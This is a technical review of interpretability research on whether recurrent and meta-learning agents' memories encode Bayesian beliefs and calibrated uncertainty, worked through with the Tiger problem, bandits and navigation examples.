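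A memory that keeps only the latest sound fails the test. When it holds "left", its best decoder gives a probability of 0.85, which is calibrated. After a second "left", Bayes' rule gives 0.97, but the memory has not changed, so the decoder still gives 0.85.

The equation does not constrain the agent's new belief after an observation that had probability zero under the old one, because Bayes' rule is undefined in that case. If the tiger's sounds were perfectly reliable, an agent that heard "left" and then "right" could adopt any belief and still satisfy the equation.

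### Trivial interpretations

The condition is easy to satisfy if the observer can choose any model. If a Tiger agent's memory never changes, an observer could consistently say that the agent believes its hearing is worthless and therefore stays at 50/50 whatever it hears. Virgo and colleagues accept that every machine has a trivial interpretation, and that a machine's internal workings may not determine which of several interpretations is correct.

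The observer has to use the true model and also fix the starting belief at 50/50. With only the true model, in which hearing is right 85% of the time, an observer could read the unchanging memory as certainty that the tiger is on the left. That reading is also consistent, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 1 in this task. Fixing both the model and the starting belief makes the condition demanding. For deterministic machines, Virgo and colleagues prove that a consistent reading then gives the correct posterior, relative to that model and starting belief, after any sequence of inputs.

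The lead has many consistent interpretations that are not trivial. If the observer's model says that hearing is right with probability $r$, then reading a lead of $k$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{k}}$$

satisfies the condition for any $r$ above one half. A lead of two could mean a probability of 0.97 or 0.78, depending on whether $r$ is 0.85 or 0.65. The way the counter updates therefore does not show how confident the agent is. Its actions give some indication, because an agent that opens a door at a lead of two acts as if it trusts its hearing.

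The condition can also be too strict. Suppose a machine has a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other, whatever the input. Bayes' rule allows only one posterior after a given input, but the machine could then be in any state, so every state has to carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues point out that this is true however small the chance of a jump is. A Tiger counter with a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to any other value would have only trivial interpretations. Tests on real systems therefore need an approximate version of the condition.

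A later theorem makes it clearer that the mere existence of an interpretation can mean little. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace probabilities with a set of states that the agent has not ruled out. The agent may forget, so an update may put back states it could have excluded, but an update may not drop a state that is still possible. They prove that an observer can attribute such beliefs to any agent that keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range, and that these beliefs can be about the agent's actual environment.

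The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the world is in one of the states where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because the belief does not depend on anything inside the doorstop. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, but they do not offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is. The theorem's beliefs also specify only which states are possible, so they cannot represent degrees of confidence. In the Tiger problem, either sound can occur with the tiger on either side, so an agent that began with both sides possible would never rule one out.

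### Why a plain record passes

A memory that only records observations can satisfy the consistency condition, even with the true model and the right starting belief. Suppose the memory stores every sound in order, and the observer interprets each list as the exact posterior given those sounds. When a new sound arrives, the memory adds it to the end of the list. Applying Bayes' rule to the posterior for the shorter list gives the posterior for the longer one, so the two sides of the equation agree.

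The same argument applies to any memory from which a decoder can recover the exact belief after every history. For such a memory, the condition adds nothing to perfect decoding, and meeting it cannot rule out the sceptics' suspicion that the decoder does the inference.

Unlike ordinary decoding, however, the condition can identify a belief that is wrong. An agent might treat its hearing as 65% reliable when the true figure is 85%. A decoder trained on the true states would correct the agent's probabilities and hide the mistake. An observer who assumed 65% reliability would find that the agent updates consistently, although the agent's model of the world is false.

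### Two-way simulation

To detect a record, researchers also have to check whether the belief determines the memory. Mikulik and colleagues do this with a method from theoretical computer science. They treat the agent and the ideal observer as state machines, each with a rule for moving to its next state and a rule for producing an output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a map from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ that preserves both the transitions and the outputs. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

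When $N$ is the agent and $M$ is the ideal observer, the requirement on transitions is the consistency condition. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (2023) makes the same connection, stating that a consistent reading requires the machine's updates to "simulate" ideal Bayesian filtering.

Neural networks rarely match an ideal observer exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measure how close they come:

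1. They give the agent and the ideal observer the same inputs and record the state of each at every step.
2. They train one neural network to translate the agent's memory into the observer's state, and another to translate the observer's state into the agent's memory.
3. On new episodes, they measure state dissimilarity, which is the mean squared difference between a translated state and the state that the other machine is actually in.
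4. They also measure output dissimilarity. They pass the translated state to the other machine's output rule and compare the result with the original machine's output.

The map from memory to belief is a decoder, so its state dissimilarity is a decoding error. The map from belief to memory provides a new test. For example, an ideal observer has the same posterior after a coin lands heads, tails, heads as after it lands tails, heads, heads. If an agent's memory differs between the two sequences, no map from the posterior can reproduce both memories. The map with the lowest squared error returns their average, which may be a pattern the agent never produces.

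The version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger also has a colour illustrates the possible results. The ideal observer tracks both the tiger's side and its colour.

| What the memory keeps | Translation from memory to belief | Translation from belief to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Leads for side and for pitch | accurate | accurate |
| Every growl, in order | accurate | inaccurate |
| Lead for side only | inaccurate | accurate |
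| Latest growl only | inaccurate | inaccurate |

A researcher who checked only the first direction would mistake the list of growls for a belief. One who checked only the second would give a perfect score to a memory that never changed, because a constant can be predicted from anything. The outputs provide further information. For example, a memory that stores only the lead for side has lost the colour, so its state dissimilarity is high. The ideal observer would still choose the same actions from the translated state, because colour does not affect the reward.

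The practical test is weaker than the formal definition in that it translates each state in an episode separately, so an error at one step does not carry over to the next. A stricter test would put a translated memory into the network and let the network continue updating it.

### Networks trained on coins and bandits

Mikulik and colleagues applied the method to 14 families of tasks, each with episodes of 20 steps. In ten, a network predicted the next number from a random source with an unknown parameter, such as a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. The researchers chose these tasks because they could compute the ideal behaviour exactly. The ideal observer keeps only a few numbers, such as the counts of successes and failures for each arm.

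They trained ten LSTM networks on each family. The networks behaved almost identically to the ideal observers, as Ortega and colleagues had argued they would if training reached its optimum. Separate training runs began differently but converged on the same behaviour.

The translation from the networks' memory to the observer's state was very good, with almost negligible state and output dissimilarity. Translating the observer's states into the networks' memory was less successful, and the networks' outputs then often differed noticeably from the ideal ones.

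Mikulik and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the networks distinguished between histories that Bayes' rule merges, such as "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads". This explanation fits the results, but they did not directly check which histories the networks distinguished.

The method may explain part of the gap. Each memory consisted of 64 or 512 numbers, but the researchers compared only its two to four main directions of variation, matching the number of values the ideal observer needs. These directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks. When the researchers put a translated state into a network, they set all the other directions to their average values. If the network's output depended on those other directions, it would change even if the network had merged the right histories.

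Results from untrained networks confirmed that the memory-to-belief direction is a weak test. These networks already had low state dissimilarity in the bandit tasks, which the researchers attribute to the reservoir effect.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without recurrent memory, which received a fixed window of recent observations. In some tasks, these networks performed almost as well as the LSTM when the window was as long as the episode. They computed each prediction anew from the list of observations in the window. Near-ideal behaviour therefore does not show that an agent carries a belief from one step to the next.

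### Agents that also learn to predict

If networks keep needless distinctions because training does not discourage them, a different training objective might help. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by comparing two agents with nearly the same architecture. Both had a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units and a small network that chose actions.

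The reward signal trained every layer of the reward-only agent, but only the part of the predictive agent that chose actions. The predictive agent's recurrent layer and bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward. The bottleneck described a probability distribution over a few abstract variables. A penalty discouraged large changes in this distribution from one step to the next, and so discouraged the agent from recording details that did not improve its predictions.

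They used six kinds of task:

- The ordinary bandit had two arms with fixed but unknown chances of paying out, and lasted 40 steps.
- In the changing bandit, each arm switched at random between a better and a worse state over 300 steps. It had three versions, with different payoffs and switching rates.
- The ordinary Tiger problem had listening accuracies of 80% and 70%.
- In the moving Tiger problem, the tiger changed sides with probability 0.1 at each step.
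- The oracle bandit had ten ordinary arms and an eleventh that revealed which of them was best.
- In the cart task, an agent moved along a track towards a goal at +1 or −1. It had to infer which from a noisy reward based on its distance from the goal.

The oracle bandit tests whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information. One of the ten ordinary arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives one tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner. The agent has six pulls. Using the oracle first and then the winning arm earns 25.55 on average before discounting, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until the agent finds the winner earns 14.4. But the oracle's reward is never more than 1, so an agent that considers only immediate rewards has no reason to choose it.

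Both agents came close to ideal performance on most tasks, but only the predictive agent did so in the oracle bandit and in the hardest Tiger problem, where the tiger moved and listening was 70% accurate. In the oracle bandit, the reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle arm first but did not consistently use what it revealed.

The table gives the state dissimilarities for the bottleneck, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. The numbers are comparable only between the two agents on the same task and in the same direction.

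| Task | Memory to belief: reward-only | Memory to belief: predictive | Belief to memory: reward-only | Belief to memory: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
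| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that prediction brings the memory closer to the ideal belief. The table supports this, but the kind of improvement differs between tasks. In the Tiger problems, a decoder could recover the belief from the reward-only agent's memory at least as well as from the predictive agent's. With 80% accuracy and a tiger that stayed still, the typical error in the probability of "left" was about 3 percentage points for the reward-only agent and 6 for the predictive agent. The predictive agent did better only in the reverse direction, when the memory was recovered from the belief, which suggests that its bottleneck contained fewer distinctions that are absent from the belief. In the ordinary bandit, the oracle bandit and the cart task, it did better in both directions.

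In the reverse comparison, a memory with smaller activations gives smaller squared errors, so some of the difference could reflect scale unless the researchers first put the two memories on a common scale. In the oracle bandit, however, the reward-only agent's error was 22 times the other agent's, and that agent also did much worse in the memory-to-belief direction, where both agents had the same target.

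The oracle bandit is still a limited test of belief. Kuo and colleagues compared the states on episodes generated by the ideal agent, which always pulls the oracle first. In these episodes, the belief starts with all ten arms equally likely and becomes certain after one pull. A good match shows that the bottleneck stored the oracle's answer, but the task contains no intermediate degrees of confidence. The Tiger problems and the changing bandits do include them, and both agents' memories could be decoded well on those tasks.

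### The recurrent layer and the bottleneck

In both agents, a decoder could usually recover the belief from the recurrent layer with little error, but reconstructing the layer's state from the belief produced large errors. For the ordinary bandit, this reverse error was 11.43 for the reward-only agent's recurrent layer and 21.37 for the predictive agent's, compared with 5.38 and 0.81 for their bottlenecks. On this task, learning to predict did not make the predictive agent's recurrent layer more compact than the reward-only agent's.

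Before training, the recurrent layers already mapped well onto the ideal observer's states in the ordinary bandit. Kuo and colleagues therefore warn against relying on decoding alone.

If belief is defined by how it is updated, it matters how the network computes its bottleneck. The network carries its recurrent layer from one step to the next and recomputes the bottleneck from that layer at every step, without feeding the bottleneck back into it. The bottleneck may therefore follow the path that Bayes' rule prescribes even though the network never computes one bottleneck state from the previous one. The bottleneck is the layer that most resembles a belief, but it is a summary of the recurrent layer, which keeps more of the past.

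### What produced the compact memory

The reward-only agent had a bottleneck of the same size as the predictive agent's but did not form a compact belief, so a narrow bottleneck was not enough to produce one. Kuo and colleagues also varied the size of the predictive agent's bottleneck in the oracle bandit. Sizes of one or two were too small and reduced both performance and the match with the belief. Larger bottlenecks, up to a size of 32, matched the belief about equally well.

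To test which parts of the training mattered, the researchers removed the penalty on changes in the bottleneck. The match with the belief worsened in most tasks but improved slightly in the changing bandits. In the oracle bandit, the memory-to-belief error rose from 0.08 to 24.4, while the belief-to-memory error rose only from 2.33 to 2.64. One would expect this if the bottleneck had lost the oracle's answer, because a memory with less information is easier to predict from the belief. The recurrent layer still contained the answer, with a memory-to-belief error of only 0.14.

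In another variant, the researchers also let the reward signal train the predictive agent's recurrent layer. This brought little or no further improvement, and they attribute the belief-like memory largely to prediction. Prediction seems to contribute by itself, since even without the penalty the predictive agent had a lower reverse error than the reward-only agent in the ordinary bandit, the oracle bandit and the cart task. But the penalty was also important in several tasks, and fully separating the two effects would require testing a reward-only agent with a comparable penalty.

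### Transfer to a different accuracy

Kuo and colleagues suggest that a more belief-like memory helps an agent cope with new tasks. They took agents trained on the moving Tiger problem with 70% listening accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent averaged −15.9, close to the best possible return, while the reward-only agent averaged −25.6.

The difference is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the memory. The reward-only agent had already fallen short of ideal performance at 70%, so it may have been worse at Tiger in both settings.

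Good performance at 80% also does not show that the predictive agent computed the right probabilities there. Starting from 50/50, a single "left" should raise the probability to 0.70 in the training task and to 0.80 in the new one. An agent that kept applying the 70% rule would fail the consistency condition for the new task. It would be too cautious and listen for slightly too long, but it could still earn a good return. The researchers would have to compare the agent's updates with those of both ideal observers to find out which rule it was using.

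In a second transfer test, agents trained first on oracle bandits where the winner was always one of arms 1 to 5, and then on bandits where it was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new set faster.

### Must a belief merge equivalent histories?

Under two-way simulation, it counts against an agent if its memory differs after two histories with the same posterior. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent and the ideal observer are computationally equivalent, but it is less clear that an agent should have to pass it to have a belief. For example, a detective who remembers which witness spoke first may have the same opinion about the culprit as one who has forgotten.

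The consistency condition allows such extra memory, because a reading map may assign the same belief to many internal states. Virgo and colleagues describe one machine that counts two kinds of input separately and another that keeps only the difference between the counts. They suggest that the first machine can "inherit" the second one's belief, because the two counts determine the difference. By this standard, an agent that fails to merge histories may still have a belief, though not a minimal one.

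Without any requirement to merge histories, however, a complete record would also count as a belief. It is more useful to compare memories by how much they merge. After 20 tosses of a coin, there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible numbers of heads. A memory that kept the number of heads and the result of the last toss would need 40 states. Like a complete record, it would fail an exact two-way simulation, but it would have merged nearly all the histories that Bayes' rule merges. A network with this memory would have mostly learned that the order of the tosses does not matter.

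It also matters whether the remaining distinctions affect what the agent does. The networks in Mikulik and colleagues' study made nearly ideal predictions, so whatever they remembered about the order of the tosses can have had little effect on those predictions. The extra information would be harder to dismiss if it changed the agent's behaviour later, for instance in episodes longer than those in training. A researcher could test this by swapping the memories of two networks that had seen "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads", then giving both the same further tosses. If the swap never changed a prediction, the two memories would store the same belief in different ways.

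## Does memory hold uncertainty or only a best estimate?

Two agents in the Tiger problem can both have heard more sounds from the left, but the evidence may justify 85% confidence for one and 99.5% for the other. Decoding the correct side from an agent's memory does not show whether the memory also holds this difference in confidence. To find out, a researcher has to compare histories that lead to the same best guess and check whether the memory still varies with the strength of the evidence.

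### Scoring decoded probabilities

When the exact posterior is known, the most direct score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the decoded probabilities. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2016) divides this divergence by the mutual information between the correct answer and the network's inputs to get the percentage of information lost. The loss is 0% for a network that reproduces the posterior and 100% for one that always reports the prior probabilities.

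A memory can have low information loss and still carry no information about confidence. Suppose a Tiger agent listens three times and remembers only which side it heard more often. The majority is right 94% of the time, so the best decoder gives that side a probability of 0.94 in every episode. The exact posterior is 0.995 when all three sounds agree, which happens in 62% of episodes, and 0.85 in the rest. The decoder's log-likelihood is −0.23, compared with −0.18 for the ideal observer, and the information loss is only 9%. This memory would pass the 10% threshold that Orhan and Ma use when they count how many units a network needs for most of their tasks.

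A calibration curve would not reveal the problem either. To draw one, a researcher groups the decoder's predictions by probability and plots how often the predictions in each group were right. The decoder for the majority memory produces a single point, at a predicted probability of 0.94, which matches how often it is right because training on the labels calibrated it. The curve is more informative if the researcher freezes the decoder and tests it under new conditions, or if the probabilities come from the agent's own output.

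### Matched histories

Confidence is usually correlated with other variables, most commonly elapsed time, and a decoder can use those instead. Suppose the agent remembers only the majority side and the number of sounds. The best decoder then gives that side a probability of 0.85 after one sound, 0.94 after three and 0.97 after five. These probabilities rise with the number of sounds, much as the ideal observer's do on average, but the memory contains nothing about whether the sounds agreed.

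Matched histories separate the two:

| Sounds, oldest first | Best guess | Exact probability of "left" | Best decoder for majority side and number of sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| right, left, left | left | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| left, left, left | left | 0.995 | 0.94 |

The two longer histories have the same best guess, the same length and the same latest sound. If the decoder gives them different probabilities, and the difference is in the right direction, the memory must contain something about the earlier evidence. As the opposite check, the decoder should give the same probability for the single "left" and for "right, left, left", although they differ in length.

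The agent's own episodes may contain no suitable pairs. An agent that follows the optimal Tiger rule stops listening as soon as one side leads by two. Its lead is therefore one after an odd number of sounds, and either two or zero after an even number. At zero there is no best guess, so whenever the agent favours a side, the number of sounds alone determines how confident it should be. A researcher who recorded only these episodes could not tell whether the memory tracks confidence or just counts steps, and would have to make the agent keep listening past the point where it would normally stop.

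### Criteria for a code of uncertainty

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for uncertainty in the brain. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) organise the evidence under four criteria. Neural activity is sensitive to uncertainty if it changes when uncertainty changes. It is specific if it still changes with uncertainty when a competing feature is held fixed, and invariant if it does not change with that feature when uncertainty is held fixed. It is functional if it causes behaviour. In the table, the competing feature is elapsed time. Comparing the two three-sound histories tests specificity, and comparing the two histories with a posterior of 0.85 tests invariance.

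Task difficulty can mislead researchers in the same way. A faint image leaves an observer less sure of what it shows, so activity that tracks the image's contrast will also appear to track uncertainty. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Bang and colleagues that varied uncertainty about a direction of motion by changing both the strength of the motion and how close its direction was to the boundary between two categories. The measured activity still tracked uncertainty when either feature was held fixed.

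Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, put the criteria into formulas. They give "specificity" a different meaning, the share of the variation in neural activity that the feature explains, and call the test with a competing feature held fixed "conditional sensitivity". If $u$ is the exact level of confidence, $m$ the memory and $n$ the number of sounds, conditional sensitivity is

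$$\frac{I(u; m \mid n)}{H(u \mid n)}$$

where $H(u \mid n)$ is the uncertainty about the level of confidence that remains once the number of sounds is known. In a set of recordings with equal numbers of one-sound and three-sound episodes, the memory for majority side and number of sounds has an ordinary sensitivity, $I(u;m)/H(u)$, of 0.46. Its conditional sensitivity is zero. A memory that contained the full lead would score 1 on both.

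Expected reward is an especially awkward confound for agents trained on reward, and Walker and colleagues list it as one for the brain too. In the Tiger problem, a larger lead makes the agent more confident and also makes opening a door more valuable, so a memory that stored only this value would appear to store confidence. A researcher could separate the two by varying the prize and telling the agent its size. Opening the door is worth about 6.7 both with a lead of one and a prize of 25.5 and with a lead of two and the usual prize of 10, but the posterior is 0.85 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

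*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) argues that an experiment with only one source of uncertainty can't distinguish a code for uncertainty from a code for that source. It proposes that a code for uncertainty should stay the same whatever the source. Suppose a Tiger agent is told in each episode whether its hearing is 85% or 65% reliable. A lead of one with good hearing gives a posterior of 0.85, and a lead of three with poor hearing gives nearly the same one, 0.865. If the memory encodes uncertainty, a decoder trained only on episodes with good hearing should also work on those with poor hearing. If it fails, the memory may contain the lead and the reliability separately, without combining them into a probability.

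### Linear memory and discounted evidence

A memory can lead to the right guess even when the probabilities it implies are far from the posterior. Zhao and colleagues show how this happens in linear recurrent networks. They prove that such a memory can reproduce the exact belief logits (the logarithms of the belief before rescaling), but the proof requires every state to have a single successor. In that case, the Bayes filter only has to move these logarithms to new states and add the evidence. When a state has several possible successors, the prediction step adds probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate logarithms.

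For transitions that are nearly deterministic, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear filter that gradually discounts old evidence. If the hidden state normally stays the same, the filter keeps a number $w(s)$ for each possible state $s$ and updates it by

$$w_t(s) = (1-\delta)\,w_{t-1}(s) + \delta \log P(o_t \mid s)$$

where $\delta$ is the discount. Rescaling the exponentials of these numbers so that they add up to 1 gives the filter's own probabilities.

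Consider a tiger that never moves, with $\delta = 0.1$ and no initial preference for either side. In the exact calculation, each "left" adds 1.735 to the log-odds. The filter adds only a tenth of that, 0.1735, and reduces its previous total by 10% each time. After three sounds from the left, its log-odds are

$$0.1735 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx 0.470$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The exact log-odds are 5.204, and the exact probability is 0.995. Both calculations favour the left, but the first makes it little better than a coin toss and the second makes it nearly certain.

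More evidence would not close the gap. The filter's log-odds are a weighted average of the evidence from individual sounds, so its probability can never exceed 0.85, however many sounds agree. Discounting old evidence does not by itself justify this limit. An ideal observer would also have to discount old evidence if the tiger changed sides with probability 0.005 at each step, but a long run of agreeing sounds would still raise its confidence to about 0.999.

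A decoder could easily hide the discrepancy. Multiplying the filter's log-odds by 11 turns 0.62 into 0.995. The same factor gives a probability of 0.87 after a single "left", and between 0.80 and 0.89 after two "lefts" and a "right", depending on their order. The exact probability is 0.85 for both of these kinds of history. A researcher who fitted a logistic decoder to these short histories would therefore find a nearly correct posterior, although the filter's own probabilities are badly underconfident. The filter carries graded information about the evidence, and it would pass a rough version of the matched-history test.

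Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how often the filter's best guess is wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scale of the random departures from the deterministic pattern. With a suitable discount, the long-run probability of a wrong guess is at most of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The exact Bayes filter's error shrinks at the same rate. In the proof, if no departure has occurred recently, the filter has had time to average out the noise and its guess is almost always right. If one has, the guess may be out of date. The filter takes a period proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to catch up, and the chance of a departure during that period is of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The discount must therefore shrink as departures become rarer, but slowly enough for the filter to recover between them.

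In a simulation with two hidden states, 80% accurate observations and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, Zhao and colleagues report a "clear discrepancy" between the discounting filter's log-odds and the exact filter's. The discounting filter still identified the state well. A smaller discount made its log-odds smoother but made it slower to detect changes in the state.

The researchers also tested the discounting filter as an agent's memory in a game called RingWorld. The agent moves around a ring of 12 positions, trying to stay on two goal positions and avoid three traps. It sees only which of four beacons is strongest, with some noise, and its moves sometimes go wrong. The researchers supplied the memory and trained only the parts of the agent that chose actions and estimated values. Agents using the discounting filter quickly learned to earn high returns. Exact beliefs gave the best returns, but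 agents given exact logits learned slowly and erratically because the logits drifted towards ever larger negative numbers. A memory with the wrong confidence can therefore support good behaviour, and here it was easier to learn from than exact logits.

The discounting filter made the agent somewhat less accurate. In one recorded episode, two unlikely beacon readings led the discounting filter to a wrong estimate of the agent's position, but not the exact filter. Zhao and colleagues also built this memory by hand, so their results show what linear memory can do, but not what a linear network learns when trained with reward.

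### Training on correct answers

Orhan and Ma examined what ordinary networks learn when trained without explicit reference to probability. They trained small networks on nine tasks from perception experiments, with only the correct answer as feedback. The inputs simulated populations of noisy neurons, and a factor called the gain controlled how reliable the inputs were on each trial.

When the answer was a category, the network's outputs came close to the exact posterior, as expected from training with a logarithmic penalty. When the answer was a number, the researchers trained the network to minimize squared error, which is lowest when the network outputs the posterior mean. This loss does not directly reward the network for representing how wide the posterior is.

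To find out whether the width was there anyway, Orhan and Ma trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues and then froze its middle layer. They connected this layer to a new network that also received a third cue, and trained only the new parts. The best way to combine the cues is to weight each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the first two cues together give an estimate of 10, and the third gives 16 with a variance of 2. The best combined estimate is 12 if the first two cues have a combined variance of 1, but 14 if their variance is 4. To combine the cues well, the network therefore needs information about the reliability of the first two cues as well as their estimate.

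The combined network performed almost optimally, so the frozen layer had preserved most of the information about the posterior's width. Orhan and Ma also showed that models that ignored reliability by giving every cue equal weight did much worse in most tasks. Random middle layers of the same size also performed much worse than trained ones, although random recurrent networks had done well in the simpler conditioning tasks.

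The networks also generalized to reliabilities absent from training. In one test, a network trained only on two equally reliable cues still weighted the cues correctly when one was up to five times stronger than the other. This is stronger evidence than good performance on familiar trials, because the network could not have learned a separate response to each combination.

In several tasks, the number of active units in the middle layer reflected reliability. Stronger inputs left fewer units active, while the average activity stayed about the same. But input strength, or gain, was the main source of uncertainty in these experiments, so Lippl and colleagues' objection applies. A layer that encoded the gain would show the same pattern as one that encoded the posterior's width.

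### The copycat objection

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, raise a more general objection to the frozen-layer test. A "copycat" layer that only copied its inputs would do just as well, because the new network could compute the reliability from the copy. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore require a probabilistic code to contain the posterior and discard whatever the posterior does not depend on.

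They repeated some of Orhan and Ma's experiments with two kinds of decoder, one to recover the exact posterior from the network's activity and the other to recover the original inputs. In one task, a recurrent network tracked a moving quantity from noisy observations. The exact solution is a Kalman filter, a version of the Bayes filter for linear systems with Gaussian noise, which weights each new observation against the previous estimate.

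Tracking with known noise would be a poor test of whether memory holds uncertainty, because the Kalman filter's variance then depends only on the number of steps. A step counter would be enough to recover it. Kalburge and Lengyel changed the observation noise from one 40-step trial to the next without giving the network the noise level. The width of the exact posterior then depends on how scattered the observations are, not just on the number of steps.

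Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that none of the trained networks developed a minimal code for the posterior, and that the networks recoded their inputs instead. This weakens the claim that training on correct answers produces Bayesian inference, but it does not show that the networks kept only a best estimate, since a layer can preserve the width of the posterior along with other information. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for a weaker kind of probabilistic representation, in which a layer keeps extra information but a linear decoder can read out the posterior without that information.

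### The shortage of tests in recurrent agents

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test whether the memory of a recurrent agent trained on reward carries calibrated confidence. Kuo and colleagues come close with their Tiger experiments, in which decoders recovered the probability of "left" from the agents' memory fairly accurately. But the reported errors are averages over whole episodes, and in the Tiger problem elapsed time can explain much of the variation in confidence.

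*Setting up for failure* (2025) compares a trained network with an ideal observer that has to decide whether a sight and a sound came from the same place. When the two cues are far apart, the exact posterior has two peaks, one for a shared source and one for separate sources, and the network's sampled answers reproduced both. This is good evidence that the network's responses reflected more than a single best estimate, but it comes from the network's output, not from decoding its memory.

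*A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits of working memory* (2026) shows that a recurrent circuit can change its uncertainty separately from its estimate. When a cue indicated which remembered item mattered, the circuit's uncertainty about the strength of that memory fell without a matching rise in the expected strength. But the researchers derived the circuit from a Bayesian model, so this does not show that training would produce such a circuit.

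Researchers have also checked the beliefs of agents built on language models, which can state probabilities or keep written notes. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, Dixon (2026) tested an agent that inferred the state of financial markets. The agent persistently gave a high probability to "crisis" although the markets stayed fairly calm. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that the written memories of such agents usually store a single conclusion and lose the alternatives. For example, an agent that has noted that a software service failed is less likely to try it again, and so less likely to discover that the note is wrong.

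## Position uncertainty in navigation agents when places look alike

In the Tiger problem, the tiger can be in only two places, so a single number describes the whole belief. An agent in a building can be in hundreds of places, so a best guess and a confidence level may leave out much of what it should believe. Perceptual aliasing, where different places look the same, adds to the difficulty. An agent that has just entered one of two identical-looking corridors should give some probability to each and none to the space between them. This belief is multimodal, meaning it has separate peaks, and many decoders cannot output such a belief even if the memory contains it.

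### Decoders for two corridors

Suppose the corridors lie 0 and 10 metres from the west wall of a building. The agent's history gives a probability of 0.6 to the corridor at 0 metres and 0.4 to the one at 10 metres. A researcher trains a decoder to output the agent's position $c$ with the lowest possible squared error. Its average penalty is

$$0.6\,c^2 + 0.4\,(10-c)^2$$

which is lowest at the mean of the belief, $c = 4$. The penalty there is 24, compared with 40 for answering 0 and 60 for answering 10. The decoder therefore places the agent 4 metres from the wall, between the corridors, where it cannot be.

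Having the decoder also output a margin of error does not solve the problem. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of 4.9 metres and still peaks at 4 metres. A researcher who knew there were only two corridors could convert the mean back into probabilities, since 4 metres is 40% of the way from one to the other. But if there were a third corridor at 4 metres, an agent certain that it was there would produce the same mean.

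| Decoder | Output for the two corridors |
|---|---|
| Position, trained on squared error | 4 m |
| Position, trained on absolute error | 0 m |
| One normal distribution | centre 4 m, standard deviation 4.9 m |
| Grid classifier | 0.6 for the cell at 0 m, 0.4 for the cell at 10 m |
| Mixture density | a peak of weight 0.6 at 0 m and one of weight 0.4 at 10 m |
| Generative model | samples, about 60% at 0 m and 40% at 10 m |

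Only the last three methods, the grid classifier, the mixture density and the generative model, can show both peaks. A grid classifier divides the floor into cells and gives each one a probability. A mixture density is a sum of several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. A generative model produces possible positions, or possible images of what the agent will see, and the researcher counts how often each kind occurs.

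The classifier has to assign probabilities to whole positions, or to combinations of position and heading if the heading is also uncertain. Suppose the agent is in either the south-west or the north-east corner of a room. Separate classifiers for the east–west and north–south coordinates would each output 50/50, and together they could not exclude the other two corners.

A decoder that can show two peaks may produce them itself, because it can learn from its training labels how often agents are in each corridor. Suppose agents enter two corridors equally often and see a faint cue that is right 60% of the time. The decoder can report probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 if the memory has kept the cue, but only 0.5 and 0.5 if the memory has lost it. The usual score, average log loss, is 0.673 in the first case and 0.693 in the second, so it barely separates the two memories. A researcher would have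 to compare the decoded probabilities with an ideal observer's for each history.

### Predictive memory in a grid and two hallways

Guo and colleagues applied a grid classifier to the memory of GRU networks. The classifier assigned probabilities to positions and to four compass headings. The networks were trained only to predict, using recordings of agents that moved at random. One network predicted the next image. Others used contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to distinguish an image that comes later from one picked at random. Some of these also received the actions the agent would take before the later image.

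In a small square room, the agent saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it. At first this was all empty floor, and the decoder spread its probabilities widely, excluding only the positions that the agent's moves had made impossible. At step 32 the top wall came into view, and the decoder narrowed its output to three neighbouring states. About 20 steps later it settled on one and stayed certain for the rest of the episode. Empty floor looks the same everywhere, so the decoder could not have made these estimates from the latest observation alone, and the memory must have kept information about earlier moves and sightings.

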